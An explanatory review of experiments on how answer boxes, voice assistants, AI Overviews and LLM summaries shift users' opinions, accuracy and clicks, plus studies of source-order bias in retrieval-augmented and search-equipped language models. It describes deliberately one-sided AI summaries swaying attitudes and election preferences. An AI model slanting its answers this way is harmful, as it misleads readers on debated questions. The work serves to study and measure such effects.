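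It is also unclear whether four arguments in one text persuade as much as four separate pages. Pages by different authors can look like independent support in a way that a single text doesn't, but readers might also treat a single text as a verdict on all the sources. One-sidedness can also help. On questions with a right answer, the students in the experiment by Pogacar and colleagues did best when nearly everything they saw supported the correct answer.

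## A single answer from an answer box or a voice assistant

Search engines gave single answers long before language models wrote them. In 2014, Google began showing some answers in a box above the links, and it calls this box a *featured snippet*. Unlike an AI summary, a snippet usually quotes a passage from a single web page. Voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa and Apple's Siri read out one answer without a list of links.

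In the main experiments on these formats, researchers wrote or picked the answers beforehand, and participants couldn't ask questions in their own words. The results are therefore about older, scripted assistants. The advantage of this design is that the researchers knew exactly what the answer said and could change it without changing the rest of the page.

### A biased box above the links

*The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, which Epstein and three colleagues published in 2022, describes three experiments with 1,736 Americans. The first two again used the Kadoodle search engine and the 2010 Australian election. In the first, all 421 participants saw a ranking that favoured one candidate, and about half also saw an answer box above it that favoured the same candidate. In the second, with 177 participants, the results alternated between pages for Julia Gillard and pages for Tony Abbott, so only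 the answer box could favour a candidate.

| Page | People | VMP | Average shift towards the favoured candidate (11-point scale) | Results opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased ranking, no box | 208 | 44.1% | 1.96 | 4.25 |
| Biased ranking, matching box | 213 | 48.7% | 1.89 | 3.35 |
| Balanced ranking, biased box | 119 | 38.6% | 0.89 | 3.45 |
| Balanced ranking, no box | 58 | – | – | 4.00 |

Adding an answer box to a biased ranking made little difference. Vote manipulation power (VMP), which looks larger than the net change, rose by less than five points, and chance could easily explain that increase. The box had no additional effect on the 11-point scale of voting preference. People with a box opened about one fewer page on average, though they searched for almost as long.

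The box had a clear effect even when it appeared above balanced results. VMP was 38.6%, which Epstein and colleagues translate into 19 or 20 people in every 100 switching if voters start out evenly split. The effect appears weaker on the 11-point scale, where the box moved preferences less than half as far as a biased ranking had. Many of those who switched may have had only a slight preference to begin with.

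The two experiments suggest that an answer box influences readers most when the other results don't already favour the same side. If the top results all favour Gillard, a box that praises her adds little to what readers will soon see anyway, but if the results are evenly split, the box may decide whom they favour. This comparison is loose because it spans two separate experiments, the second of which was fairly small. But it implies that a one-sided box does the most harm on debated questions, where a good results page would show both sides.

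In the second experiment, the answer box changed votes without significantly changing how much people liked or trusted the candidates. Epstein and colleagues attribute this to the box containing almost no information about the candidates. However, two of their three test results would pass the usual 5% threshold, so these opinions may have shifted a little too.

### Boxes that name the better candidate

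The experiments tested answer boxes that openly endorsed a candidate at the top of the page. One box began "Julia Gillard is the better candidate" and quoted a page that praised her for laughing off Abbott's remarks. The other said the same of Abbott and quoted a description of Gillard as "clueless" about education.

Real answer boxes sometimes give a verdict. In 2017, one of the researchers searched for "google play vs spotify", and Google showed a box quoting *Business Insider* as saying that Google's own music service was better. An ordinary answer about an election is more likely to be slanted by what it includes and leaves out. Readers might be less likely to notice this slant, but it might also persuade them less, and these experiments can't show which effect matters more.

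Noticing the bias seemed to reduce its effect in one experiment but not in the other. When only the answer box was biased, VMP was 12.5% among people who reported bias and 44.4% among the rest, although just 23 people reported it. When the ranking was biased too, VMP was higher among those who reported bias (76.9%) than among the rest (40.7%). The same happened in the earlier ranking experiments, and the reason may again be that people who reported bias had read more of the slanted pages.

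### Snippets about medical treatments

Bink, Zimmerman and Elsweiler (2022), in *Featured Snippets and their Influence on Users’ Credibility Judgements*, tested snippets on questions with a right answer. They asked 96 people in the UK whether four treatments work, such as melatonin for jet lag and sealants for preventing tooth decay. Each participant saw one page with ten ordinary results, one with a correct snippet at the top, one with an incorrect snippet, and one with a snippet that contradicted what the participant had just said. Every page contained equal numbers of correct and incorrect results.

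An incorrect snippet lowered the share of right answers from 62.5% to 32.3%, while a correct one raised it from 60.4% to 75.0%. Without a snippet, accuracy fell from 69.8% to 65.6%. In the experiment by Pogacar and colleagues, accuracy fell to 23% when eight of the ten results on a page were wrong, so a single incorrect snippet on a balanced page brought accuracy nearly as low.

The published test statistics are too large, because they seem to count each person's answer ten times, once for every result on the page. Working back from them gives 33 people who switched from right to wrong after an incorrect snippet and 4 who switched the other way, which is still a far bigger imbalance than chance would produce. After a correct snippet, 24 people switched to the right answer and 10 to the wrong one, so the evidence that correct snippets help is much weaker.

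People were also more confident after the search when they had seen a snippet, whether it was right or wrong. Their average confidence on a seven-point scale was 4.89 with either a correct or an incorrect snippet, and 4.41 with none. They rated the incorrect snippets as more credible than the correct ones. The difference in credibility may only reflect the particular texts, since there were just two snippets per question.

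Participants had to rate the credibility of all ten results, so they can't simply have overlooked the other side. But the snippet differed from the other results in content as well as position. Bink and colleagues chose snippets that answered the question directly, while the other results had automatic summaries of whole pages, so the snippet may have been the clearest answer available. Participants also couldn't open any of the pages to check.

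### Snippets about debated questions

*Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes* (Bink, Schwarz and colleagues, 2023) reports a preregistered study of 182 people with mild views on whether obesity is a disease, whether students should wear uniforms or whether intellectual property rights should exist. Each participant saw a snippet that argued for one side, followed by nine results that alternated between the two sides, and could open the pages.

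Attitudes moved by an average of 0.55 points towards support on a seven-point scale after a snippet in favour, and by 0.28 points towards opposition after a snippet against. The two groups differed by 0.70 standard deviations. Draws and colleagues found no effect of ranking when they only reordered a balanced list, but their main test ignored the direction of each attitude change, so the two results are hard to compare.

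Exposure may explain part of this. Only 17.6% of participants opened any result, and about half of all clicks went to the page the snippet came from. Most of them must have formed their opinion from the results page, where the snippet was the most prominent text.

Bink and colleagues had no group without a snippet, so they can't separate the effect of the box from the effect of coming first. The same text might have had just as much effect if it had appeared as an ordinary link at the top.

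Some participants adopted the snippet's reasoning as well as its conclusion. Of the 99 people who had not previously used its type of argument (moral or economic, for example), 32 used it afterwards. Bink and colleagues sorted arguments into seven types, so they compare this with the one in seven expected by chance. That benchmark is rough because some types are much more common than others on a given topic. Still, many participants explained their reasons carefully instead of just copying what they saw, and one doubted that the snippet came from a reputable source.

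### A simulated Alexa

The third experiment in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* removed the results page. Its participants were 1,138 Americans who had barely heard of Scott Morrison or Bill Shorten, who stood against each other in Australia's 2019 election. Participants read a short biography of each candidate and chose between them, then picked one, four or six questions from a list of ten. When they clicked on a question, a simulated Alexa called Dyslexa spoke the answer.

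Unlike the boxes, the quoted voice answer didn't say who was better. When participants asked which candidate wanted a stronger relationship with the United States, one group heard that Morrison did, while Shorten wanted more trade with Russia and China. Another group heard the same answer with the names swapped. For some participants, the second answer they heard favoured the other candidate, to make the bias less obvious.

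| Answers heard | People in biased groups | VMP | Net change per 100 people | Reported bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 142 | 43.8% | 23 | 4.9% |
| Four, all for one candidate | 153 | 59.5% | 31 | 23.5% |
| Four, the second for the opponent | 156 | 59.2% | 27 | 5.1% |
| Six, all for one candidate | 145 | 65.8% | 34 | 40.7% |
| Six, the second for the opponent | 154 | 50.0% | 27 | 7.1% |

(The net changes are estimates, worked back from the published percentages and test statistics.)

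In the control groups, support changed by 7% or less. The first answer produced a net gain of 23 people in 100, and hearing six answers instead of one added only about 11 more. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* describes a similar build-up when people encountered the same bias on several platforms in turn.

Suspicion rose with the number of one-sided answers, from 4.9% of people after one answer to 40.7% after six. A single answer gives people nothing to compare it with. Including one opposing answer removed most of the suspicion, as one opposing link had in the ranking experiments. It also weakened the effect somewhat. With four answers, including an opposing one barely changed VMP but reduced the average shift on the 11-point scale from 2.4 points to 1.5.

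Epstein and colleagues have inconsistent evidence for their conclusion that noticing bias makes people trust a single answer less. Among people who heard four one-sided answers, vote manipulation power was 21.7% for those who reported bias and 75.0% for those who did not. Among people who heard six, the figures were nearly equal, at 63.3% and 67.4%.

### Whether the shift was a mistake

It is debatable whether these participants made an error of judgement. An American who hears that one candidate wants closer ties with the United States has a reason to prefer him. If the answer is true and the voter has only a short biography to weigh against it, changing their vote is quite sensible. Epstein and colleagues swapped the names, so one version of each answer had to be false, but participants had no way to check. The experiment shows that people believe an assistant about unfamiliar candidates,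 but not that the single-answer format distorts how they weigh what they hear.

Epstein and colleagues nevertheless extend the results to real elections. They calculate that more than 2.9 million votes could move to one candidate if 10% of 150 million American voters were undecided and every answer those voters received favoured that candidate. The calculation uses the VMP from the answer-box experiment, so it assumes that Americans would respond to answers about their own presidential candidates as they did to answers about two Australian candidates they had barely heard of.

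Newer experiments suggest that talking to a chatbot can shift people's political attitudes. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes one in which over 2,300 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris in 2024. On a 100-point scale, Harris voters moved almost 4 points towards Trump after talking to the pro-Trump chatbot, and Trump voters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris after talking to the pro-Harris one. Few people changed how they planned to vote. The effect can be larger on less familiar subjects. In *AI-Supported Information Seeking*, biased search information strongly affected attitudes to ranked-choice voting, a system in which voters list candidates in order of preference. People who already knew of the system were less affected.

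### Whether voice makes an answer more persuasive

Epstein and colleagues point out that VMP was higher in all five voice groups than the 38.6% produced by an answer box above balanced results. This doesn't show that spoken answers persuade more than written ones, because the two experiments used different elections and differently worded answers, and people who saw the box could also read up to thirty other pages. To isolate the effect of voice, the voice experiment would have needed a group that read the same words on a screen.

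Such a comparison exists for quiz questions. Schreuter, van der Putten and Lamers (2021), in *Trust Me on This One*, gave 163 people a general-knowledge quiz with 20 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, a scripted assistant offered a hint, and participants could change their minds. The hint came as text, in a robotic voice or in the recorded voice of an actor. It never confirmed the first answer and was often misleading. On the number of rings on the Olympic flag, for instance, the assistant said that the rings stand for continents and that there are seven continents. (The flag has five rings.)

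People changed 19.4% of their answers after a written hint, 23.1% after a hint in the robotic voice and 30.0% after one in the human voice. Only the difference between the written hint and the human voice was statistically significant. The robotic voice may have a small effect that a study of this size would miss, but these results better support the idea that sounding human matters. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), an experiment with 2,165 Americans, is consistent with this idea because people saw a simulated language model as more human when it used speech as well as text.

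Schreuter and colleagues had no group that answered twice without a hint, and some participants probably would have changed their answers anyway. They also counted every change, including changes from a wrong answer to the right one. Their figures therefore measure how often people changed their answers, which only partly reflects how often the assistant misled them. Participants who said they knew about AI changed their answers less often.

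Evidence is mixed on whether speech influences choices and attitudes more than text does. In experiments described by Stanford's business school, Mariadassou, Bechler and Levav found that recommendations for products such as beer and blenders had more influence when people heard them than when they read them. People may resist more when the subject is politics or health, where the stakes are higher than in choosing a beer. *From SERPs to Sound* (2026) cites preliminary work that found no significant difference in attitude change between people who used a results page and people who listened to an AI-generated podcast.

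*Is Hearing Really Believing?* by Gaiser and Utz reports the two experiments that most closely match a voice search, each with about 400 people. Participants either read a short answer laid out like a search result or heard an Alexa voice speak the same text. Some answers contained errors, such as advice to feed a wolf if you meet one. People generally found the spoken answers more credible, but Gaiser and Utz did not test whether the answers changed anyone's opinion on a debated question.

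Errors and the lack of a named source also damaged credibility less when people heard the answer than when they read it. The finding about sources matters for real assistants because most of Alexa's answers had no identifiable source in an earlier study by Dambanemuya and Diakopoulos, which Gaiser and Utz cite.

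## AI summaries above the results: what people look at, open and conclude

AI summaries now appear where answer boxes used to, even on divisive subjects. The ADM+S Centre (2026), an Australian research centre, reported that nearly half of the political and news searches in one study produced an AI Overview. According to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026), 60% of US adults say they read these summaries at least sometimes, 30% say they don't and 10% aren't sure.

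Researchers have measured where people look on search pages with AI summaries above the results, what they open and what they think afterwards. Each study used different people and pages, so combining the results requires some inference.

### Where people look

Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026), in *An Eye Tracking Study*, recorded the eye movements of 36 people in a Melbourne laboratory during ten search tasks. Each task began with a short story, such as one about a regular donor who wants to know how much the average American gives to charity each year. Participants then clicked a link that ran a ready-made query and saw a copy of a Google results page with an AI Overview above ten links. They could open the links and take as long as they wanted.

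On average, participants looked at the overview for 27.3 seconds and at all ten links together for 14.8 seconds, although the links contained 2.8 times as many words. They spent 170 milliseconds per word on the overview, compared with 99.5 on the first link and 70 on the second. Adults usually read at around 250 milliseconds per word, so participants probably skimmed the overview or read about two thirds of it. Only 25 of the 36 participants looked at the tenth link.

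The overview seems to draw attention mainly away from the top link. In a 2020 study led by Zhijing Wu, the first link got 31% of viewing time on a page with only links, and 20% when a short direct answer stood above it. Allawati and colleagues compared this with their own results, in which the first link got 9% under an AI Overview. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different pages, tasks and people. Among the links below the overview, people still looked at the first one most and gradually less at the ones further down.

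People don't automatically look at whatever is at the top of a results page. Buscher and colleagues found in 2010 that when advertisements appeared above the results, the first ordinary result still got the most attention. Allawati and colleagues therefore suspect that people read AI overviews partly because they find them interesting, and not only because of their position. Their experiment can't test this, because every page had an overview and it was always at the top. For the same reason, it can't show how long the same people would have spent on the links if there had been no overview.

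The kind of task made some difference. When people only had to find a fact, they spent 32.9 seconds on the overview and 13.5 on the links. When they had to understand a subject, they spent 25.9 and 18.5 seconds, a gap that could be due to chance. People may rely more on the links when a question is harder to answer in a few lines, but ten tasks are too few to be sure. The researchers also left out health and politics to avoid upsetting anyone, which excluded many of the questions where a one-sided summary would matter most.

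Real AI Overviews link to their sources, but Allawati and colleagues removed the links because they didn't work with the eye-tracking equipment. Removing them might have kept people reading the overview when they would otherwise have followed a link. It may also have lowered their trust, and four participants complained about the lack of sources.

The 33 people who answered questions about trust spent most of their viewing time on the overview, but only 12 trusted it more than the links. Fifteen trusted the links more, and 6 had mixed views or saw no difference. Eight mentioned the need to check the overview. When asked which was more useful, 15 chose the overview and 12 the links.

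The summaries seemed even less influential in interviews. In *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews*, Wardle, Urbani and Wang (2025) asked people to think aloud while searching for health information. About a third commented on the overviews, and five said they skipped them. One of the five remembered that Google's AI had told people to eat three rocks a day. Nobody reported ending their search at the overview. The interviews took place while Google was temporarily scaling back the feature, so people had little experience of it. They were also talking to a researcher, which might have made them search more carefully than usual.

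### What people open

Records of ordinary browsing show that many people stop at the summary. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google on a desktop computer and asked them to install a browser extension for two weeks. For 374 participants, chosen at random, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. For a control group of 396, it only recorded what they did. The remaining 295 got Google's chat-based AI Mode.

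Over 95% of people in the first two groups either noticed no change to their search page or weren't sure whether it had changed. The extension recorded when an overview would have appeared, so Agarwal and Sen could compare the same kinds of searches with and without one. The table shows the average number of clicks to outside websites, excluding advertisements.

| Type of search | Clicks per search in the control group | Clicks per search with overviews hidden |
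|---|---|---|
| All searches that triggered an overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Overview at the top of the page | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Overview lower down | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| No overview triggered | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Overviews reduced clicks by 38% on the searches that triggered them, which were about 42% of the total. On the other searches, where the extension had no overview to hide, the two groups behaved almost alike, which is strong evidence that the overviews caused the difference. People who saw overviews didn't make up for the fewer clicks by searching more.

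People opened no outside page in 72% of searches with an overview, compared with 54% without one. The overview therefore kept people from opening any outside page in about 18 searches out of 100, so the 38% drop doesn't mean that 38% of people stopped reading websites. In more than half of searches, people would have relied on the results page anyway, as most participants did in the earlier experiment on featured snippets and debated questions.

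When an overview appeared at the top of the page, clicks fell in all parts of the list. Clicks on the first link dropped from 0.23 to 0.12 per search, and those on the second from 0.09 to 0.04. People who still opened a result kept their usual preference for the top ones. Few used the links in the overview itself. In an article for ProMarket, Agarwal and Sen put clicks on those links at about 8% of the total.

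*The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026), a later version of the analysis, gives almost the same result, a fall of 39.8%. The marketing news site PPC Land reports that the effect in this version was clear for searches for information, which were 71% of the total. It reports no clear effect for searches aimed at reaching a particular website or buying something, though there were fewer of these.

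In the revised analysis, people who saw overviews and people who didn't spent similar amounts of time on the pages they opened and were about equally likely to go straight back to the results. Overviews seem to make people skip pages they would have read as well as useless ones, since skipping only useless pages should have made the remaining visits longer or more satisfying.

People forming an opinion therefore have fewer chances to meet an argument that the summary left out. Agarwal and Sen didn't measure opinions or record whether the unopened pages disagreed with the overview, so it's unknown whether anyone's judgement suffered. People noticed no loss or gain. Both groups gave Google about 4 out of 5 for overall satisfaction, and they rated the quality of its information and the ease of finding it equally well.

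### Whether the top position causes the drop in clicks

An overview at the top of the page nearly halved clicks, while one lower down made no difference. Position may not explain all of this gap, because Google chose where to put each overview, and Agarwal and Sen point out that the two kinds of searches may differ in other ways. For example, Google might place an overview lower when one of the links is obviously what the person wants, and such an overview might have had little effect even at the top.

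The study's figures reduce this worry a little. With overviews hidden, people clicked 0.60 times per search when the overview would have been at the top, and 0.69 times when it would have been lower. These rates are fairly close, so the two kinds of searches seem to call for similar amounts of clicking. That makes position a more likely explanation, but only an experiment that varies the overview's position at random could confirm it. Over 80% of overviews were at the top.

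The AI Mode group, who had no ordinary results page, clicked even less, making 0.36 clicks per search compared with 0.52 across all the control group's searches. The true gap may be larger, because Agarwal and Sen counted a whole conversation, including follow-up questions, as one search. But many people left this group or installed other extensions to get around AI Mode, and those who stayed probably differed from those who left. The AI Mode group was still less satisfied than the control group, by more than a point on a five-point scale.

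### Why the Pew figures are only correlational

Before this experiment, the best-known click data came from the Pew Research Center. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025, including 68,879 different Google searches. People clicked a search result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the overview on only 1% of visits to pages that had one.

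People also ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 16% for other pages. The summary may have answered their question, but the researchers counted a session as over when someone left the browser for five seconds or more, which would include switching to an email program.

These are correlations because nobody assigned the overviews at random. In this sample, Google showed them more often for long queries, queries that began with a question word and queries with both a noun and a verb. People who type "how many ounces are in a pound" are likely to get an overview, but even without one they would click less than people who type the name of a shop to find its website.

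Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for these features of the query and for differences between people, and the gap remained. They couldn't adjust for some things, such as how complicated the question was. They collected the results pages on 10 and 11 April, up to six weeks after the searches, so some people may not have seen the overview that the researchers found. PPC Land reports that Google dismissed Pew's figures as the result of "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset".

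The field experiment suggests that the Pew comparison was not badly wrong. In the control group, people averaged 0.38 clicks per search with an overview and 0.63 per search without one, the same kind of comparison Pew made. When the extension hid the overviews, the average for the first kind of search rose to 0.61, so most of the gap in that sample came from the overviews themselves.

The share of visits with a click is much lower in the Pew data, partly because Chapekis and colleagues counted only the next page someone visited. Google also showed overviews on far fewer searches at the time (18%). The two studies agree on the direction and rough size of the effect, but their percentages don't measure quite the same thing.

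### What people conclude

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, a preregistered experiment by Yiwei Xu and colleagues, tested whether summaries change people's minds. In April 2025, 2,004 US adults each saw a mock results page about raw milk, fluoride in drinking water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. The page had twelve results in random order, of which four described benefits, four described harms and four were neutral.

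Some pages also had an AI summary of about 100 words. Xu and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to write it from the same twelve results but to mention only the benefits or only the harms. The summary appeared at the top or in the middle of the page, and a control group saw none. After browsing the page, participants rated the product or practice on scales such as "harmful" to "beneficial". They also said how likely they were to use it and what they thought of a related policy, such as restricting the sale of raw milk.

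| Page | People | Attitude (average, out of 6) | Intention to use (average, out of 6) | Policy view (average, out of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits summary at the top | 406 | 3.89 | 3.65 | 2.23 |
| Benefits summary in the middle | 401 | 3.74 | 3.53 | 2.26 |
| No summary | 396 | 3.43 | 3.45 | 2.18 |
| Harms summary in the middle | 399 | 3.17 | 3.19 | 1.89 |
| Harms summary at the top | 402 | 2.92 | 3.01 | 1.79 |

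(Higher numbers are more favourable to the product or practice. The policy questions asked about support for restrictions, so the researchers presumably reversed those scores.)

On average, summaries about benefits moved attitudes 0.38 points in favour, and summaries about harms moved them 0.40 points against. Researchers usually call effects of this size small (d = 0.25 and 0.27, or about a quarter of a standard deviation). The averages could reflect many people moving slightly or a few moving a lot.

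Results for the other two measures were weaker. Summaries about harms made people less willing to use the product and changed their policy views, with d a little over 0.2 for both. Summaries about benefits had no clear effect on either. The difference between the two kinds of summary was within the range of chance, so these results don't show that summaries about harms persuade better. Among people who noticed and read the summary, those who got one about harms rated it as more useful.

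The summaries added no new facts but repeated one side's points in a connected text. This fits an exposure effect, since the page as a whole was no longer balanced. People may also have treated the summary as a verdict on the twelve results. The experiment had no unlabelled or human-written summary for comparison, so it can't show whether it mattered that an AI had written the text.

Xu and colleagues argue that extra reading can't explain the effect, because reading times didn't differ significantly between their five groups. But people with a summary spent about 99 seconds on the page on average, compared with 86 for those without one. With the four summary groups combined, chance alone would produce a gap that large in only about one in a hundred studies. People probably did read a little more when there was a summary, and everything extra they read supported one side.

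The effect is about as large as that of older answer boxes. Attitudes differed by 0.63 standard deviations between the two groups with a summary at the top, compared with 0.70 in Bink and colleagues' study of snippets on debated questions. The topics were different, so the match could be a coincidence, but there is no sign here that AI summaries persuade people more than quoted passages do.

Some of the summaries were misleading. The one in favour of raw milk, for example, included the claim that the milk contains bacteria that help people with lactose intolerance. Participants who had seen false information got a correction at the end. Xu and colleagues report averages over all four topics, so it isn't clear whether people resisted the less accurate summaries. This matters because a shift towards a summary is only a mistake if the summary is wrong or leaves out something important.

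### Content matters more than place

The experiment is also the best available test of whether putting the summary first matters. Compared with no summary, a summary in the middle of the page moved attitudes an average of 0.28 points towards its side on a six-point scale. A summary at the top moved them 0.48 points. The top position therefore added about 0.2 points, which is less than the effect of the mid-page summary.

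The evidence for this extra effect is fairly weak. Across both kinds of summary, chance alone would produce differences this large about 2% of the time. Placement had a significant effect for summaries about harms (d = 0.17) but not for those about benefits (d = 0.10). These two effects don't differ reliably, so there is no good reason to think that placement matters only for summaries about harms. Placement had no significant effect on intentions or policy views.

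Xu and colleagues predicted an effect on all three measures but found it on only one. With a strict correction for testing three measures, even that result would fall just short of statistical significance. However, *First Impressions* also found that AI summaries influenced people more when they came before other material. Together, the two studies suggest that a summary's position has a real but small effect.

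Xu and colleagues call the extra shift anchoring, and order probably had some influence beyond any effect on how many people read the summary. Around 78% of people with a summary at the top noticed it and said they had read it, compared with 73% of those with one in the middle. That difference is too small to explain most of the extra shift.

The gap in readership would be much wider on a real results page. Participants in this experiment were told to browse the whole page, so nearly all of them would have reached the middle. Left to themselves, people look mostly at what they can see without scrolling. In the eye-tracking study, about 44% of each page was visible at first, and people looked at that part four times as long as at the rest. Moving summaries down the page would reduce their influence mainly because fewer people would read them.

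Position strongly affects whether people see a summary, but once they have read it, which side it supports affects their opinions more than where it appeared. A biased summary in the middle of the page would therefore still shift readers' opinions, and moving a fair one to the top would do little harm. How a language model picks and orders its sources also matters, because it affects what the summary contains.

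### How far the mock pages resemble real searches

Participants in the experiment by Xu and colleagues could not click on anything. This is fairly realistic, because people in the field experiment opened no outside page in 72% of searches with an overview. But the people who do click are probably those who care most about the answer, and they might find arguments that return them to their original view.

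Participants also hadn't asked the question themselves. The mock search box contained a neutral query, "what should I know about raw milk?", while a real user might type "raw milk dangers" and already lean one way. The web addresses were invented, so people couldn't use a familiar source to judge whether the summary was reliable.

All the summaries in the experiment were completely one-sided, although the results below them were balanced. Kirsten and colleagues found that real summaries are sometimes mixed. A summary that leans only slightly to one side would presumably have a smaller effect, and the experiment did not test whether a balanced summary would leave opinions unchanged.

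Each participant saw one page and gave their opinion straight afterwards. Half finished the whole study in under five minutes. As in the election experiments, the shift may fade later or build up with repetition. The average shift of 0.4 points measures the first impression a summary makes, so it can't be multiplied by the number of Google users to estimate an effect on public opinion.

### Familiarity and trust in AI

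People less familiar with a topic changed their views more after reading about its benefits, which is consistent with the election experiments. Familiarity made no clear difference for summaries about harms. Xu and colleagues asked about familiarity after people had seen the page, so the page may have made some of them feel better informed than they were.

On most measures, people who trusted AI more moved further towards the summary, but trust made no difference to how far warnings changed attitudes. *AI-Supported Information Seeking*, a preregistered experiment on ranked-choice voting, found instead that people with more prior trust in AI were less affected by biased search information. People who assumed that machines are generally reliable or objective were more easily swayed.

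Timing might explain some of this conflict. Xu and colleagues measured trust after participants had read the summary, so those who found it convincing might have reported more trust in AI as a result. The two experiments also used different topics and search tools, and "trust in AI" can mean anything from liking chatbots to believing everything they say. People who use AI a lot may trust it in general and still know where it makes mistakes.

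In the field experiment, Agarwal and Sen found no reliable link between people's trust in AI and how much the overviews reduced their clicks. The reduction was larger for people who were more comfortable using AI tools. Hiding the overviews added 0.28 clicks per search for them and 0.15 for the rest. The effect was also larger for people over 37 than for younger people.

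## The order in which a model reads its sources

In their experiment on one-sided summaries, Yiwei Xu and colleagues chose which side each summary took. In a real search system, the side an answer takes depends on steps users don't see. The system retrieves pages that match the query and puts their text into the model's input, one page after another. The model then writes a single answer from them. Engineers call this method *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG).

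When a model reads sources on a debated question, one side's page has to come first. If the model gives more weight to earlier pages, the order of the pages could affect how much of the answer each side gets and which side the user reads about first.

### Three articles in six orders

Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, tested whether source order affects a model's summary, using 120 news articles about abortion from six American outlets. Ma formed 40 sets of three articles of similar length, with one for abortion rights, one against and one neutral. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then summarised each set six times, once for every possible order. Ma instructed it to write a neutral overview of 150 to 220 words that fairly represented all sides.

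Ma used three automatic scores to compare each summary with its articles. One of them, BERTScore, estimates how similar two texts are in meaning, even when their wording differs. On this score, summaries were closer to an article when it came first than when it came second or third, whatever its stance on abortion. Scores for second and third place didn't differ. Position explained about 7% of the variation in scores for articles that were neutral or supported abortion rights, and 4% for those that opposed them.

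The other two scores, ROUGE-L and SummaC, showed no significant effect. ROUGE-L measures how much a summary repeats an article's words in the same order, and SummaC estimates whether the article supports the summary's statements. Ma suggests that the model adopts the vocabulary and argument of the first article without copying its sentences. That is possible, but none of the scores measured which side a summary favoured or mentioned first. A summary could be slightly closer in meaning to one article and still treat both sides fairly.

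The experiment also covered only one topic and one fairly old model. The instructions told the model that the articles took different sides, so the effect might be larger without that reminder. Order could also matter within a single source. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) proposes testing this by counting how many summaries of a text are clearly closer to its first third than to its middle. This might matter for a product review that opens with praise and ends with complaints, because a summary that favours the opening could make the product seem better than the full review does.

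### When the model does the searching

Ma gave the model every article in full. In many newer systems, the model instead writes a search query, gets a list of results and chooses which to open. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) tests whether the order of those results affects the model's answers.

Xiao and Yu used short documents about invented people and events, so that models couldn't answer from memory. One question asked who directed the "Stellenbrook Symposium" in 2003. The first page of results contained one document naming Ines Ashdown (the right answer), one naming Maren Morrow (the wrong answer) and one naming neither. They changed only which of the two names came first. Each model had three steps before it had to answer, and each search or opened document took one step.

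In a separate test, the models had no search tool and received all five relevant documents in full at the start, with either a right or a wrong one first.

| Model | Extra wrong answers with the wrong document first: searching | Extra wrong answers with the wrong document first: all evidence supplied | Declined to choose while searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | +66.0 | +0.5 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +45.5 | 0.0 | 8% |
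| Qwen3-Next | +34.5 | +7.5 | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +33.0 | −1.0 | 41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +26.0 | 0.0 | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +21.3 | +0.5 | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +16.5 | 0.0 | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +15.0 | 0.0 | 14% |
| Claude Fable 5 | +9.6 | 0.0 | 27% |
| GLM-5 | +7.6 | 0.0 | 89% |

(The extra wrong answers are in percentage points. The searching result for Fable 5 is unreliable because many responses were missing.)

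When models searched, nine of the ten gave more wrong answers if the wrong document came first, with increases of 7.6 to 66 points. When they had all the evidence, order had a detectable effect only on Qwen3-Next.

This contrast is hard to interpret because the models had different evidence in the two tests. Three of the five documents supported the right answer, so a model that had them all could follow the majority. A model that searched saw only one document for each name on the first page, which gave it little reason to prefer either, and it had only two steps left. The experiment therefore shows that models often favour the first document when the evidence is evenly split, but it can't show that searching itself makes them more sensitive to order.

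The measure also misses some effects because it counts only wrong answers, not refusals to choose. GLM-5 seems the least affected, but it rarely chose an answer. When it did, it almost always chose the name in the first document, judging by the published counts. Order may also have had some effect when models had all the evidence. GPT-5.6 Luna answered correctly 141 times out of 200 with a right document first and 125 times with a wrong one first, mostly because it declined to choose more often when the wrong one was first. That difference could be due to chance.

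Models reached the wrong answer in different ways. When the wrong document came first, Claude Opus 5 gave the wrong answer in none of the 58 trials where it opened the document with the right name, and in 43% of the 142 trials where it didn't. This resembles the exposure effect in people. MiniMax M2.5 gave the wrong answer in 66% of the trials where it opened the right document, which looks more like a true order effect. These comparisons are only suggestive, because the models chose which documents to open and the short extracts in the results often already showed the names.

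### Shuffled documents

Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, found much less sign of a preference for early documents. They gave ten short passages to each of three small models (versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma) and asked questions such as who wrote the screenplay for the film *May*. They measured each passage's influence by removing passages in different combinations and recording how the probability of the model's original answer changed.

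When Randl and colleagues gave three models passages in order of relevance, the first passages had the most influence on all three. When they shuffled the passages, influence spread evenly across the positions, so the early passages had apparently mattered more because they were more relevant.

The passages averaged about 50 to 90 words, and Randl and colleagues suspect that models can process such short inputs completely. The questions had factual answers, which often appeared in only a few of the passages, so a model that finds the answer in the seventh passage doesn't need to rely on the first. By contrast, Ma's three articles were all relevant, and Xiao and Yu's two documents were equally authoritative but contradicted each other. Order may therefore matter most when the content doesn't settle the question, as with many debated topics.

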